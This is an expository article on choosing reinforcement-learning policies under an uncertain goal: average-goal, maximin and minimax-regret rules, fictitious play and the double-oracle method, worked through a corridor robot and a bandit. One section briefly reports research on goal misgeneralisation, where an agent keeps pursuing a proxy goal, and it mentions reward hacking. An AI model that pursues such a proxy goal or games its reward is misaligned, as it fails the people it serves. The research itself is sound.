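# Reinforcement Learning When the Goal State Is Uncertain: Planning for the Worst Goal or the Average Goal

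## The problem of serving a goal that has not been identified

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, learns how to act from a numerical reward. Most of the theory takes the reward function as given and studies how to find the behaviour that collects the most reward. Eysenbach, Tyo and colleagues (2019) observed in *Reinforcement Learning with Unknown Reward Functions* that papers tend to assume the reward is either known exactly or not known at all. An agent with no reward can do little but explore its surroundings until it is given a task. Many practical problems fall between these extremes. The designer can list a few goals the agent might have to serve, and perhaps say how likely each one is, but does not know which is the true one.

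The agent must act without knowing which candidate goal is the true one. It can maximize its average reward across the candidates, which may mean serving a likely goal well and failing an unlikely one completely. Or it can give up some reward under the likely goal so that it does acceptably under every candidate. Statisticians worked out the basic mathematics of this choice in the mid-twentieth century with experiments in mind, and reinforcement learning now uses it.

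### Markov decision processes, policies and returns

The usual model of an agent that acts over time is the Markov decision process, or MDP. For example, a robot might move along a corridor with room A at one end, room B at the other and a waiting point M in the middle. The *states* are the robot's possible positions. The *actions* are moving left, moving right and staying put. The *transitions* are the probabilities of landing in each state after a given action, so the model can account for a wheel that sometimes slips. The *reward* is a number attached to each step. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action. An *episode* is one run from start to finish.

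Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*, write a Markov decision process as a tuple $(S, A, T, R, \gamma, \mu)$: the states, the actions, the transition probabilities, the reward function, a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and the probabilities of starting in each state. Eysenbach and Levine (2019), in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, note that a discount of $\gamma$ has the same effect as a probability $1-\gamma$ of the episode ending at every step, so one can drop the discount and add up the rewards.

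A *policy* is a rule, possibly random, for what the agent does in each state. The *return* is the total reward that a policy collects in an episode. Since both the world and the policy can be random, a policy's score is its expected return. When the agent sees the whole state and the reward function is fixed, some non-random policy always achieves the best score. When the true goal is hidden, this remains true for some ways of choosing a policy but not for others.

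A *goal* is the reward function that the agent should serve. In the simplest case, reaching one *goal state* gives a reward of 1, and every other state gives 0.

### Three ways to end up in the wrong room

Suppose the robot enters room A while the person who needs it is in room B. At least three different explanations fit this behaviour, so they are easy to confuse.

In one version of the problem, the designer writes down the wrong goal. The robot works correctly and reaches A, as the reward function specifies, but A is not what the designer wanted. Researchers call this reward misspecification. *Reward Learning*, a set of lecture notes by Van Roy (2025), illustrates it with King Midas, who got exactly the golden touch he had asked for. The notes also use a three-state example to show how small the mistake can be. The agent can reach a large reward only by passing through a stepping-stone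 state, where it receives −1 per step, and after collecting the reward it returns to a common state where it lingers for a long time. Suppose the designer regards the stepping stone as progress and writes in a reward there one twentieth the size of the large one. If the large reward is big enough and the wait long enough, the best policy for the written reward stays on the stepping stone forever. Its true average reward is −1, the lowest that any policy in the example can get.

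In another case, nothing written down is false, but the goal is one of several and the agent does not know which. The robot has learned that the person is usually in A and sometimes in B, so it goes to A, but this time the person is in B. Going to A may still have been a reasonable bet. Eysenbach and Levine give the examples of a household robot that has to infer its user's wishes from the user's behaviour, and of a physician who prescribes based on a belief about the patient's illness and tries something else if the patient comes back. They suggest that most problems to which people would want to apply reinforcement learning are arguably of this kind, with the written reward standing in for an imperfect belief about the goal. They do not try to measure how common such problems are, but their examples show that the situation is ordinary.

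In the remaining story, the reward function correctly rewarded the robot for finding the person, wherever the person was. But during training the person was nearly always in A, so the robot learned a policy of going to A. This is *goal misgeneralisation*, the competent pursuit of a *proxy goal* that requires the same behaviour as the true goal in most training situations but not in all situations.

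*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent in a simulated 3D world that earned reward for visiting coloured spheres in the correct order, which it could learn by following an expert bot. The researchers then replaced the expert with a bot that always took a wrong order. The agent kept following, avoiding obstacles but accumulating negative reward, even though it could observe the reward. For contrast, they also flipped the agent's view upside down, and it got stuck near the top of the map. Shah and colleagues count only the first failure as goal misgeneralisation, because there the agent kept its skills but used them to pursue the wrong goal. The first failure is also worse in terms of reward, since an agent that does nothing or moves at random in this world usually ends with a reward of 0 or 1.

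The literature's terms do not distinguish these problems very clearly. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) attributes many cases of a wrongly written goal to "under-specification". *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, instead attributes goal misgeneralisation to an underspecified goal, because several goals fit the training data and differ on new data. Both usages are defensible, so it is safer to distinguish the problems by where the fault lies. A misspecified goal is a fault in the reward function, a hidden goal is a gap in the agent's information, and a misgeneralised goal is a fault in the policy that training produced. These problems can occur together, as when a designer writes an imperfect reward and then trains an agent that generalises badly even from that reward.

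What follows is mainly about the hidden goal, partly because it helps with the other two. A designer who suspects the written reward can treat it as one candidate among several instead of as the truth. Van Roy illustrates this with the genie, who could have spared Midas by doubting the wish and checking whether it was meant to cover food. The link to training is less direct. If several goals fit the training situations equally well, the designer also faces a set of candidates, but the uncertainty is about which one the finished policy will pursue. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the reward is reliable in the rare situations where the true goal and the proxy differ. It leaves to future work the harder case in which the true goal is uncertain in those situations.

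### Room A, room B and the midpoint

When the goal is hidden, the model of the world stays fixed and only the reward function is uncertain. Eysenbach and colleagues define this "unknown reward setting" as a family of MDPs that are identical except for the reward. In their driving example, the physics is the same for every passenger, but passengers weigh speed, safety and comfort differently. Lutz and colleagues use a broader concept, the uncertain MDP, in which the candidates share states and actions but may differ in both transitions and rewards.

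The *candidate set* contains the goals that the agent or its designer thinks might be the true one. A *prior* gives each of them a probability. In the corridor there are two candidates. The goal of serving room A has probability 0.9, and the goal of serving room B has probability 0.1. Going to the right room earns 1 and going to the wrong one earns 0. Waiting at M earns 0.6 under either goal, which can be seen as the value of help that arrives late.

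| Policy | Return if the goal is A (prior 0.9) | Return if the goal is B (prior 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Go to A | 1 | 0 |
| Go to B | 0 | 1 |
| Wait at M | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The table assumes that the robot gets one attempt and sees nothing along the way that reveals which goal is true. It also assumes that the true goal is in the candidate set and that the returns are on a common scale, so that 0.6 under goal A is worth as much as 0.6 under goal B. The problem is equivalent to a partially observable MDP in which the goal is a part of the state that the robot cannot observe.

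A policy's score depends on how often it visits each state and on the reward there, so the same policy can score very differently under two goals. These visiting frequencies, for states or for pairs of states and actions, are called the policy's *occupancy measure*. Van Roy's notes use a related measure, the long-run share of time that a policy spends in each state. Multiplying each state's share by its reward and adding the results gives the average reward. The same sum works for the corridor if the reward depends only on where the robot ends up. If a random policy ends at A with probability 0.5, at M with probability 0.3 and at B with probability 0.2, its score under goal A is $0.5 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 0.6 + 0.2 \times 0 = 0.68$. Under goal B it is $0.5 \times 0 + 0.3 \times 0.6 + 0.2 \times 1 = 0.38$. The robot's movements are the same in both sums, and only the rewards change. Choosing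 a policy for an unknown goal therefore means choosing one set of visiting frequencies without knowing the rewards that will be used to score it.

### Three rules for choosing a policy

$G$ is the set of candidate goals, $p(g)$ is the prior probability of goal $g$, $V_g(\pi)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ when $g$ is the true goal, and $V_g^*$ is the highest expected return any policy can get under $g$.

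The *average-goal* rule, also called the Bayes-optimal rule, is to take the policy with the highest expected return when the prior weights the goals:

$$\pi_{\text{avg}} \in \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_{g \in G} p(g)\, V_g(\pi).$$

The *maximin* rule is to take the policy whose return under its worst candidate goal is as high as possible:

$$\pi_{\text{maximin}} \in \arg\max_{\pi} \min_{g \in G} V_g(\pi).$$

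The *minimax-regret* rule is to take the policy whose largest *regret*, meaning its shortfall from the best return possible under a goal, is as small as possible:

$$\pi_{\text{regret}} \in \arg\min_{\pi} \max_{g \in G} \left[ V_g^* - V_g(\pi) \right].$$

Only the average-goal rule uses the prior. Eysenbach and colleagues call the maximin policy "minimax", and Eysenbach and Levine call the problem of finding it "robust-reward control".

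The average-goal and maximin rules go back to the statistician Abraham Wald. His 1939 paper already defined prior distributions, Bayes decision rules and minimax decision rules, according to MacTutor's biography *Abraham Wald*. Wald (1950) set out the general theory in the book *Statistical Decision Functions*. In this theory, a statistician must choose a procedure without knowing which probability distribution generates the data, and each procedure has a risk, its expected cost, under each possible distribution. A Bayes solution minimises the average risk, and a minimax solution minimises the largest risk. These become the average-goal and maximin rules when the procedure is a policy, the distribution is a goal and the risk is minus the return. Wald considered the Bayes solution optimal if a prior exists and the experimenter knows it. Otherwise, the minimax solution seemed to him reasonable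 in general. He also connected the two solutions through the least favourable prior, the prior under which the minimum average risk is largest.

Leonard Savage, whose *Foundations of Statistics* first appeared in 1954, introduced regret. In the second edition, Savage (1972) defines the loss from an act as the income a person could have had by knowing the true state of the world, minus the income the act brings in that state. The minimax rule then applies to this loss. Some of Savage's colleagues wanted to call the loss "regret", but Savage found the word "charged with emotion" and thought it might suggest that people always find out what they lost. That concern applies to the corridor, where a robot that waits at M may never learn which room was the right one. Savage took little credit for the idea. Wald had always stated the minimax rule for negative income, but he treated problems where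 the best income in every state is zero as typical, and in those problems the two versions of the rule are the same.

In the payoff table, the robot goes to A under the average-goal rule, because A scores 0.9, compared with 0.6 for waiting at M and 0.1 for going to B. Under the maximin rule it waits at M, where the worst return is 0.6. It also waits at M under the minimax-regret rule, because the largest regret there is 0.4, while going to either room risks a regret of 1. These last two rules agree because the best possible return is 1 under both goals, so regret is 1 minus the return. If one goal allowed a higher best return than the other, the two rules could lead to different policies.

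## Acting for the average goal and acting for the worst one

The average-goal rule is much easier to carry out than the maximin rule because it reduces a problem with several possible goals to a problem with one.

### Averaging the goals into one reward

The simplification works because return is linear in reward. In symbols, $V_g(\pi)=\sum_{s,a} d_\pi(s,a)\,r_g(s,a)$, where the occupancy measure $d_\pi(s,a)$ now counts the expected discounted number of times that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. Only the rewards depend on the goal, so the prior can move inside the sum:

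$$\sum_{g} p(g)\,V_g(\pi)=\sum_{s,a} d_\pi(s,a)\,\bar r(s,a),\qquad \bar r(s,a)=\sum_{g} p(g)\,r_g(s,a).$$

The right-hand side is the score of $\pi$ in an ordinary MDP whose reward function is the mean reward $\bar r$. A designer can compute $\bar r$ and run any standard reinforcement learning algorithm on it. This method is the first of the three algorithms in the 2019 paper by Eysenbach and colleagues.

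In the corridor, the mean reward is 0.9 for reaching A, 0.1 for reaching B and 0.6 for waiting at M. The average-goal robot goes to A, as would a robot that knew these were the exact rewards, so the uncertainty has no effect beyond setting the means.

Some deterministic policy always scores at least as well here as any random one. A random policy's visiting frequencies are a weighted average of those of deterministic policies, so its score is a weighted average of their scores and cannot exceed the best of them.

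All this assumes that the robot learns nothing about the goal while it acts. If the robot could hear a voice from room B when it was halfway down the corridor, its best policy would depend on what it heard. A policy for the mean reward that depends only on the robot's position could not use that information.

The average-goal policy is the right choice if the prior is trustworthy and the average payoff matters most. The prior does not have to be very accurate. Going to A beats waiting at M whenever the probability of A is above 0.6, so a designer who writes down 0.9 when the true probability is 0.7 loses nothing. If the true probability is 0.5, the robot averages 0.5 by going to A when it could have had 0.6 by waiting at M. If 0.9 is correct, a hospital that sends the robot out a thousand times a year can expect about 900 successes from always going to A, and the equivalent of 600 from always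 waiting at M. The hospital may still prefer to wait if abandoning someone in B is a disaster, but then the payoff of 0 for that outcome was wrong. With a payoff of −10 for going to A when the person is in B, going to A averages $0.9-1=-0.1$, so the average-goal policy waits at M too. A designer who trusts the prior can often make the robot cautious by correcting the payoff for the bad outcome, without changing the rule.

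### The worst case as a game

The maximin rule has no such shortcut. A designer cannot first find the worst reward function and then optimise for it, because the worst goal can depend on the policy. The standard approach is to imagine a game in which the designer commits to a policy and an adversary, who knows the policy, picks the candidate goal with the lowest return. The game is *zero-sum*, meaning that the adversary loses whatever the robot gains.

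In *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*, McMahan, Gordon and Blum (2003) consider a robot that must cross a building while spending as little time as possible in view of cameras placed by an opponent. The robot has a map of the building but cannot detect the cameras. Each camera placement gives a different set of costs for the positions in the building, so the placements are the candidate goals. The maximin rule also applies when there is no opponent. In another of their examples, three judges evaluate a welding robot for speed, power use and precision, and any one of them can reject it, so the designer wants the lowest of the three scores to be as high as possible.

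Without the waiting point, the robot in the corridor can go to A or to B, and either choice has a worst-case return of 0. If it chooses by tossing a fair coin, its expected return is 0.5 whichever goal is true. If it goes to A with probability $x$, its worst expected return is the smaller of $x$ and $1-x$, which is highest at $x=0.5$. So the maximin policy is random, even though randomizing cannot improve the average-goal policy.

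The coin helps because the adversary, who knows the probabilities, has to choose the goal before the coin lands. An adversary who could wait for the result would always pick the other room, and the guarantee would drop back to 0. The 0.5 is also only an expected value, since on any single run the robot either serves the person fully or fails completely.

The adversary can randomise as well, and its random choice amounts to a prior over goals. If it picks A with probability $q$, the robot's best reply earns the larger of $q$ and $1-q$. This is never below 0.5, so the adversary can hold the robot to 0.5 and no lower. The two limits meet at the same number, and John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 shows that this is no coincidence. For finitely many goals and finitely many deterministic policies, with randomisation allowed on both sides,

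$$\max_{\pi}\min_{q}\sum_{g} q(g)\,V_g(\pi)=\min_{q}\max_{\pi}\sum_{g} q(g)\,V_g(\pi).$$

On the left side the robot commits first and the adversary replies, while on the right side the order is reversed. Both sides equal the same number, called the *value* of the game, so moving second gives no advantage here, although it normally would. This equality depends on randomisation. If the robot had to choose a single room outright, the left side would be 0 while the right side stayed at 0.5.

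When the waiting point is available again, waiting guarantees 0.6, which beats the coin toss's 0.5. Mixing the two does not help, because a robot that waits with probability $m$ and otherwise tosses the coin guarantees only $0.6m+0.5(1-m)$. If waiting were worth 0.3, the coin toss would guarantee more. Whether a maximin policy is random therefore depends on whether the environment offers a good enough compromise.

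### Least favourable priors

The priors that achieve the minimum on the right-hand side of the theorem are Wald's least favourable priors, under which even the best policy scores as low as possible. In the corridor, the best reply to a probability $q$ on A earns $\max\{q,\,1-q,\,0.6\}$:

| Probability of A | Best policy for that prior | Its average return |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Go to A | 0.9 |
| 0.6 | Go to A or wait at M | 0.6 |
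| 0.5 | Wait at M | 0.6 |
| 0.4 | Go to B or wait at M | 0.6 |
| 0.1 | Go to B | 0.9 |

Every prior that gives A a probability between 0.4 and 0.6 is least favourable. The designer's prior of 0.9 lies well outside this range, which is why the two rules disagree.

The maximin policy is always an average-goal policy for a least favourable prior. To see why, let $v$ be the value of the game. Under a least favourable prior, no policy averages more than $v$. The maximin policy gets at least $v$ under every goal, so it averages at least $v$ under any prior. Under the least favourable prior, it therefore averages exactly $v$, the most any policy can. So a robot that hedges against the worst goal acts just as it would if it were maximising the average with a different prior, and people who disagree about hedging can argue about whether that prior is reasonable. In the corridor, a robot maximising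 the average would wait at M if it gave A a probability of 0.4 to 0.6. Someone with strong evidence for 0.9 can ask why the robot should act as if the probability were that low.

The converse is false, which causes trouble for algorithms. A least favourable prior can have several best replies, and some may do very badly in the worst case. At a probability of exactly 0.6, going to A ties with waiting at M, but the worst return from going to A is 0. Park, Byeon and colleagues (2024), in *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, give a case where every deterministic best reply fails. An agent stays in one state and at each step picks one of three actions, whose rewards under two objectives are 3 and 0, 0 and 3, or 1 and 1. The least favourable weights are one half each. Under those weights the first two actions tie at 1.5 and the third gets 1. Always taking the first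 action, or always the second, yields 0 under one of the objectives. Only an even mixture of the two guarantees 1.5 per step. McMahan and colleagues had warned two decades earlier that planning against the adversary's optimal mixture yields a best response, but in general not the minimax policy.

The theorem that Eysenbach and colleagues quote from a statistics textbook requires the policy's average loss under the prior to equal its largest loss under any goal. In the corridor, waiting at M meets this condition because its loss is the same under both goals, but going to A fails it even under a least favourable prior. Their algorithm finds a least favourable prior and then trains a policy for it, without checking the condition. This works if the best reply to that prior is unique, but can go wrong if several policies tie for best.

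Park and colleagues avoid this by adding a small bonus for acting randomly, which removes the ties. In their three-action example, the resulting policy approaches the even mixture as the bonus shrinks to zero.

### Computing the policy when the environment is known

If the designer knows the transition probabilities and has a finite list of goals, no one has to play the game out. A linear programme can find the maximin policy directly. It chooses the visiting frequencies $d(s,a)$ and a guarantee $z$:

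$$\begin{aligned}
\max_{d,\,z}\quad & z\\
\text{subject to}\quad & \sum_{s,a} d(s,a)\,r_g(s,a)\ \ge\ z && \text{for every goal } g,\\
& \sum_{a'} d(s',a')=\mu(s')+\gamma\sum_{s,a}P(s'\mid s,a)\,d(s,a) && \text{for every state } s',\\
& d(s,a)\ge 0.
\end{aligned}$$

The first line of constraints requires the return to be at least $z$ under every goal. The second requires the agent to leave each state as often as it starts or arrives there, with later visits discounted. $P(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$ after action $a$, and $\mu$ gives the starting probabilities. Once the programme has found the best frequencies, the policy in each state takes each action in proportion to its frequency, $\pi(a\mid s)=d(s,a)/\sum_{a'}d(s,a')$. If two actions in the same state have positive frequency, the policy is random there.

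For the corridor, only the probabilities $x_A$, $x_M$ and $x_B$ of ending in each place matter. The guarantee $z$ must satisfy $z\le x_A+0.6x_M$ and $z\le x_B+0.6x_M$. Since the probabilities sum to 1, averaging the two inequalities gives $z\le 0.5+0.1x_M$. The right-hand side is at most 0.6, which it reaches only when the robot always waits.

That calculation weighted the two goals equally, which is one of the least favourable priors. Every linear programme has a *dual*, a second programme with the same optimal value, whose variables are weights on the first programme's constraints. Park and colleagues show that the dual here minimises the best achievable average return over weights on the goals. Its objective is convex and piecewise linear in the weights. In the corridor it is $\max\{q,1-q,0.6\}$, which is at its minimum for every $q$ between 0.4 and 0.6. In general, then, solving the first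 programme gives the maximin policy, and solving the dual gives a least favourable prior.

The programme grows with the number of states, actions and goals. McMahan and colleagues found a faster method by exploiting the fact that planning for a single known cost function is easy. Their "double oracle" algorithm keeps a short list of policies and a short list of goals. Each round has the following steps:

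1. Solve the small game in which each player can use only its list. This gives a mixture of policies and a mixture of goals.
2. Plan the best policy against that mixture of goals, which is an ordinary planning problem, and add it to the list.
3. Find the worst goal for that mixture of policies, and add it to the list.
4. Stop if neither addition is new.

The replies in steps 2 and 3 also give a lower and an upper bound on the value of the game, so the designer can stop early with a known limit on the error. The output is a mixture of policies, which avoids the problem of ties.

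McMahan and colleagues tested the double oracle method on a map of a university hall set up for robot laser tag. With 328 possible sensor placements on a grid of 54 by 45 cells, the linear programme took 104 seconds and the double oracle took 8.4. With 92 placements on a grid of 135 by 113 cells, the linear programme took 8,713 seconds and the double oracle took 18.3, although a shortage of memory caused some of the linear programme's delay. The double oracle needed only 30 rounds on the larger grid because it never used most of the paths and sensor placements. In one solution, the robot chose at random among several routes, and the opponent put nearly all of its probability on four sensor placements.

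These methods assume that the robot cannot observe its costs. If it can, the problem becomes a partially observable MDP, which is much harder to solve. A plan from the double oracle would then also miss useful moves, such as checking whether a route is under watch before taking it.

A candidate set can also contain infinitely many reward functions, for example all those under which an expert's observed behaviour would be nearly optimal. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Learning safe policies with expert guidance*, assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state and that the possible weights form a convex set. They prove that the designer can then solve the maximin problem exactly in polynomial time, given a way to solve the MDP for any one reward function. In their example of two routes, the top route earns 100 under one reward function and 70 under another, while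 the bottom route earns 90 under both. The maximin policy takes the bottom route, even though an expert took the top one. The average-goal policy also takes the bottom route, unless the first reward function has a probability above two thirds.

### A bandit with eleven possible goals

Eysenbach and colleagues introduce their method with a *bandit*, a problem in which the agent chooses one of several "arms" and the episode ends. There are 21 arms, numbered 0 to 20. The true goal is either arm 0 or one of arms 11 to 20, with all eleven equally likely. The loss is the squared distance between the chosen arm and the goal, so choosing arm 14 when the goal is 20 gives a loss of 36.

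With squared distances, the best arm on average is the one nearest the mean goal. The goals add up to 155, so their mean is $155/11\approx14.1$, and the nearest arm is 14. For the worst case, only the two extreme goals matter, so the best arm is 10, which is halfway between them.

| Arm | Average loss | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 44.1 | 100 |
| 11 | 36.9 | 121 |
| 14 | 27.4 | 196 |
| 16 | 31.0 | 256 |

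The paper gives arm 16 as the average-goal choice and arm 11 as the maximin choice, but neither is correct if the goals and the loss are as the paper defines them. Counting the arms from one instead of zero would turn arm 10 into arm 11, but it would turn arm 14 into arm 15, not 16. The slip does not affect the paper's argument. The average-goal policy still accepts a large loss under goal 0 because that goal is rare, and the maximin policy still moves towards that goal.

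In the corrected numbers, hedging by moving from arm 14 to arm 10 cuts the worst loss from 196 to 100 but raises the average loss by about 60%. Arm 14 has the lower loss under eight of the eleven goals. Randomising does not help here because the loss grows faster the further the arm is from the goal, so spreading the choice around arm 10 raises the average loss under goals 0 and 20.

The least favourable prior puts half its weight on goal 0, half on goal 20 and none on the nine goals in between. Any split between these two that gives goal 20 a probability from 0.475 to 0.525 is also least favourable, because arm 10 is still the best reply. A maximin policy can therefore depend strongly on which extreme goals the designer put in the candidate set. Removing goal 0, which had only one chance in eleven of being the true goal, would move the maximin choice from arm 10 to the arms around 15.5.

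### Why taking turns fails, and how fictitious play works

In most reinforcement learning problems, the environment is too large or too poorly known for a linear programme, so the agent has to learn by trial and error. An obvious approach is for the agent to train on the current goal, then for the adversary to switch to whichever goal is now worst, and for the two to keep alternating.

Eysenbach and colleagues use the bandit to show why this fails. If the agent starts at arm 0, the adversary picks goal 20. The agent moves to arm 20, the adversary picks goal 0, and the agent moves back to arm 0. This cycle repeats forever without reaching arm 10. In the corridor, the robot likewise alternates between A and B and never tries the waiting point. Waiting is only worthwhile when the robot is unsure of the goal, and when the robot and the adversary take turns, the robot always knows the current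 goal.

*Fictitious play*, which George Brown introduced around 1950, fixes this by having each player reply to the average of everything the opponent has done so far, instead of to the opponent's latest move. The second algorithm in Eysenbach and colleagues' paper applies it to unknown rewards. In each round, the algorithm averages all the priors the adversary has chosen and trains a policy for the mean reward under that average. It then averages the policies trained so far, and the adversary picks the goal on which this average has the lowest return. The algorithm does not need to store the old policies, because the return of a random choice among them is the average of their returns.

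Suppose the corridor robot starts out believing the goal is A. It goes to A, and the adversary picks B. The average prior is now even, so the robot waits at M. Over these two rounds, the robot has averaged 0.8 under goal A and 0.3 under goal B, so the adversary picks B again. That lowers the average probability of A to one third, and the robot tries room B. From then on, each new goal moves the average less, so the prior takes longer to cross the range from 0.4 to 0.6, where waiting is best, and the robot spends a growing share of its rounds at M.

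Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the averages always approach an equilibrium in zero-sum games. Here, the equilibrium consists of a maximin policy for the agent and a least favourable prior for the adversary. This guarantee has two limitations.

The first is that the average prior may never settle. Moon (2026), in *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point*, analyses games in which one player has a range of optimal mixtures, all of them using every option. One example has the same form as the corridor, with payoffs written as losses and a waiting point worth 0.75. The least favourable priors then run from 0.25 to 0.75. In Moon's simulation, the average prior kept swinging between the two ends of this range. Moon proves that no tie-breaking rule can make it converge when the two players move simultaneously and start without prior beliefs. While the robot waits at M, its returns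 go up equally under both goals, so the adversary keeps picking the same goal. The robot reacts only when this has pushed the average prior out of the range.

This matters because the algorithm ends by training one last policy for the average prior. If that prior is just outside the range, the best reply is to go to one of the rooms, which has a worst return of 0. The average of all the policies from training is a safer output, since Robinson's theorem shows that its worst return approaches the value of the game.

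The second is speed. Researchers measure progress by the gap between what the agent could earn against the average prior and what its average policy guarantees, which is zero at equilibrium. In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured that after $t$ rounds the gap shrinks at least as fast as $t^{-1/2}$, so that shrinking it tenfold takes a hundred times as many rounds. Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, disproved this with a game of ten actions per player where the gap shrinks only as fast as $t^{-1/3}$, even though no ties occur after the first step. Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, construct a game for every whole number $k \geq 2$ with $(k+1)^2-5$ actions per player, in which the gap shrinks only as fast as $t^{-1/k}$. With $k=4$, each player has 20 actions, and shrinking the gap tenfold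 takes ten thousand times as many rounds.

These games were constructed to make fictitious play converge slowly, and it may converge much faster on a real set of candidate goals. Abernethy and colleagues describe an earlier proof that fictitious play converges at Karlin's rate in a class of games that includes the corridor without a waiting point, as long as both players break ties by a fixed order. Some variants of fictitious play also have better guarantees. Huang and colleagues use one called follow-the-perturbed-leader, which adds random noise to the record of past play before replying to it. After $T$ rounds, the resulting policy is within a constant times $1/\sqrt{T}$ of the maximin value.

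The general bounds on fictitious play's convergence time are useless in practice for neural networks. Eysenbach and colleagues point out in a footnote that this time can grow exponentially with the number of pure strategies, and every possible setting of a network's parameters is a pure strategy. Whether the method works on such agents therefore has to be tested experimentally.

### The navigation experiments

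Each round of the full algorithm trains a policy to convergence, which takes a lot of computation, so Eysenbach and colleagues use a less demanding version in their experiments. They train a single network that takes the prior as an input, so experience gathered under one prior can still be useful under another. In the printed pseudocode, the adversary responds to the latest policy instead of the average one, and the algorithm averages the priors only to choose the final policy. Robinson's theorem does not directly cover this version. The version also relies on the network producing a sensible policy for an average prior, although most of its training may have used priors concentrated on one goal.

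The agents had to cross a plane from one corner to the opposite corner, with nine zones in between. One agent was a point that could move freely, and the other was a car that could not move sideways. Each of the 18 candidate reward functions rewarded progress towards the destination and gave either a bonus of 10 or a penalty of 10 for every step in one particular zone.

For the average-goal policy, the researchers used only the nine reward functions with penalties, all equally likely. In the mean reward, every zone carries a penalty of 10/9 per step, so the agent should avoid all of them. If they had given all 18 reward functions equal weight, the bonuses and penalties would have cancelled out, and the zones would have had no effect on the mean reward. The agent could then have driven through them under the average-goal policy, but it would still have had a reason to go around them under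 a maximin policy.

The researchers compared training on the mean reward with training on one reward function drawn at random for each episode. Both approaches optimise the same average, but the random draws add noise. Both reached the highest possible return on the point task, but neither reliably reached the destination on the car task. Training on the mean reward was slightly faster on both tasks, which the researchers attributed to the lower noise.

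In the worst-case experiments on the point task, the paper's method quickly found a policy with the highest worst-case return, while simple turn-taking cycled without converging. The least favourable prior put much of its weight on penalties in the corner and centre zones, which kept the agent out of areas where some reward function would punish it.

Neither method found a working policy on the car task. Eysenbach and colleagues had expected this, because the best worst-case return cannot exceed the best average return, and training had already failed to reach the destination reliably in the easier average-goal problem, which has no adversary. We can therefore learn little about hedging from this failure, but it leaves a bandit and one simple navigation task as the paper's only evidence for the method.

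Later work has kept the game but replaced fictitious play with gradient methods, in which both players make many small adjustments. In *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat worst-case reward as a special case of a broader problem in which the objective can be any function of the occupancy measure. They explain that a neural network makes the problem harder even when the objective is linear in that measure, because the occupancy measure is generally a non-convex function of the network's parameters, so the convexity of the linear programme is lost. For objectives that are strongly concave in the adversary's choice, they prove that their method approaches a stationary point, where small changes no longer help, though it may not be the best policy overall. Without concavity, plain gradient steps can cycle, much as turn-taking does in the corridor.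 To prevent this, they penalise both players for moving too far from a reference point.

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) gives a similar guarantee for a method that estimates the agent's occupancy measure, constructs the worst-case reward for that measure, and then updates the policy.

Gradient methods often let the adversary choose from a region of reward functions around the designer's best guess, so it matters how the distance between two reward functions is measured. Very different reward functions can lead to the same behaviour. For example, a designer can add a bonus for entering certain states and a matching penalty for leaving them without changing which policy is best. *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats such reward functions as equivalent when it defines the adversary's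 options, and this produced better robust policies than measuring the raw difference between rewards.

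## Worst return, worst regret and the rules in between

The maximin and minimax-regret rules agree in the corridor because both goals allow the same best return. When one goal is harder to reach than the other, the maximin policy may depend almost entirely on a goal that hardly any policy can reach.

### When one goal offers little

In a version of the example without the waiting point, the robot can do little for a person in room B. Going to A still earns 1 if the goal is A, but going to B earns only 0.2 if the goal is B. The wrong room earns 0, as before. A robot that goes to A with probability $x$ has an expected return of $x$ under goal A and $0.2(1-x)$ under goal B.

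The worst return is highest where the returns under the two goals are equal, at $x=1/6$. The regret is $1-x$ under goal A and $0.2-0.2(1-x)=0.2x$ under goal B. The largest regret is smallest where the two regrets are equal, at $x=5/6$.

| Policy | Return if the goal is A | Return if the goal is B | Worst return | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always go to A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Go to A with probability 5/6 (minimax regret) | 0.83 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.17 |
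| Go to A with probability 1/6 (maximin) | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| Always go to B | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |

The maximin robot goes to B, the goal with the least to gain, in five runs out of six. Compared with the minimax-regret robot, its return is 0.67 lower when the goal is A and 0.13 higher when the goal is B. If the designer's prior of 0.9 for goal A is right, the maximin robot averages 0.17, the minimax-regret robot 0.75, and a robot that always goes to A 0.9.

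The problem gets worse as B becomes harder to serve, because the maximin robot goes there more often. If the robot can earn at most $b$ there, the maximin robot goes to A with probability $b/(1+b)$ and the minimax-regret robot with probability $1/(1+b)$. At $b=0.01$, the maximin robot goes to B 99% of the time to secure a return of about 0.01. At $b=0$, every policy has a worst return of 0, so the maximin rule ranks all policies equally. Regret under goal B is then 0 whatever the robot does, so the minimax-regret robot always goes to A.

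A single unattainable goal can therefore leave the maximin rule unable to distinguish between policies. In the original corridor, with its waiting point worth 0.6, suppose the designer adds a third candidate goal that no policy can serve. Every policy now has a worst return of 0, so the maximin rule no longer favours waiting, but the minimax-regret robot still waits at M. In *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Engelen, Junges and colleagues (2026) say they use regret because worst-case return cannot distinguish a policy that performs poorly from a situation that is hard for every policy. They also mention methods for choosing among policies that tie on worst-case return. A tie-break would help at $b=0$, but not at $b=0.01$, where there is no tie.

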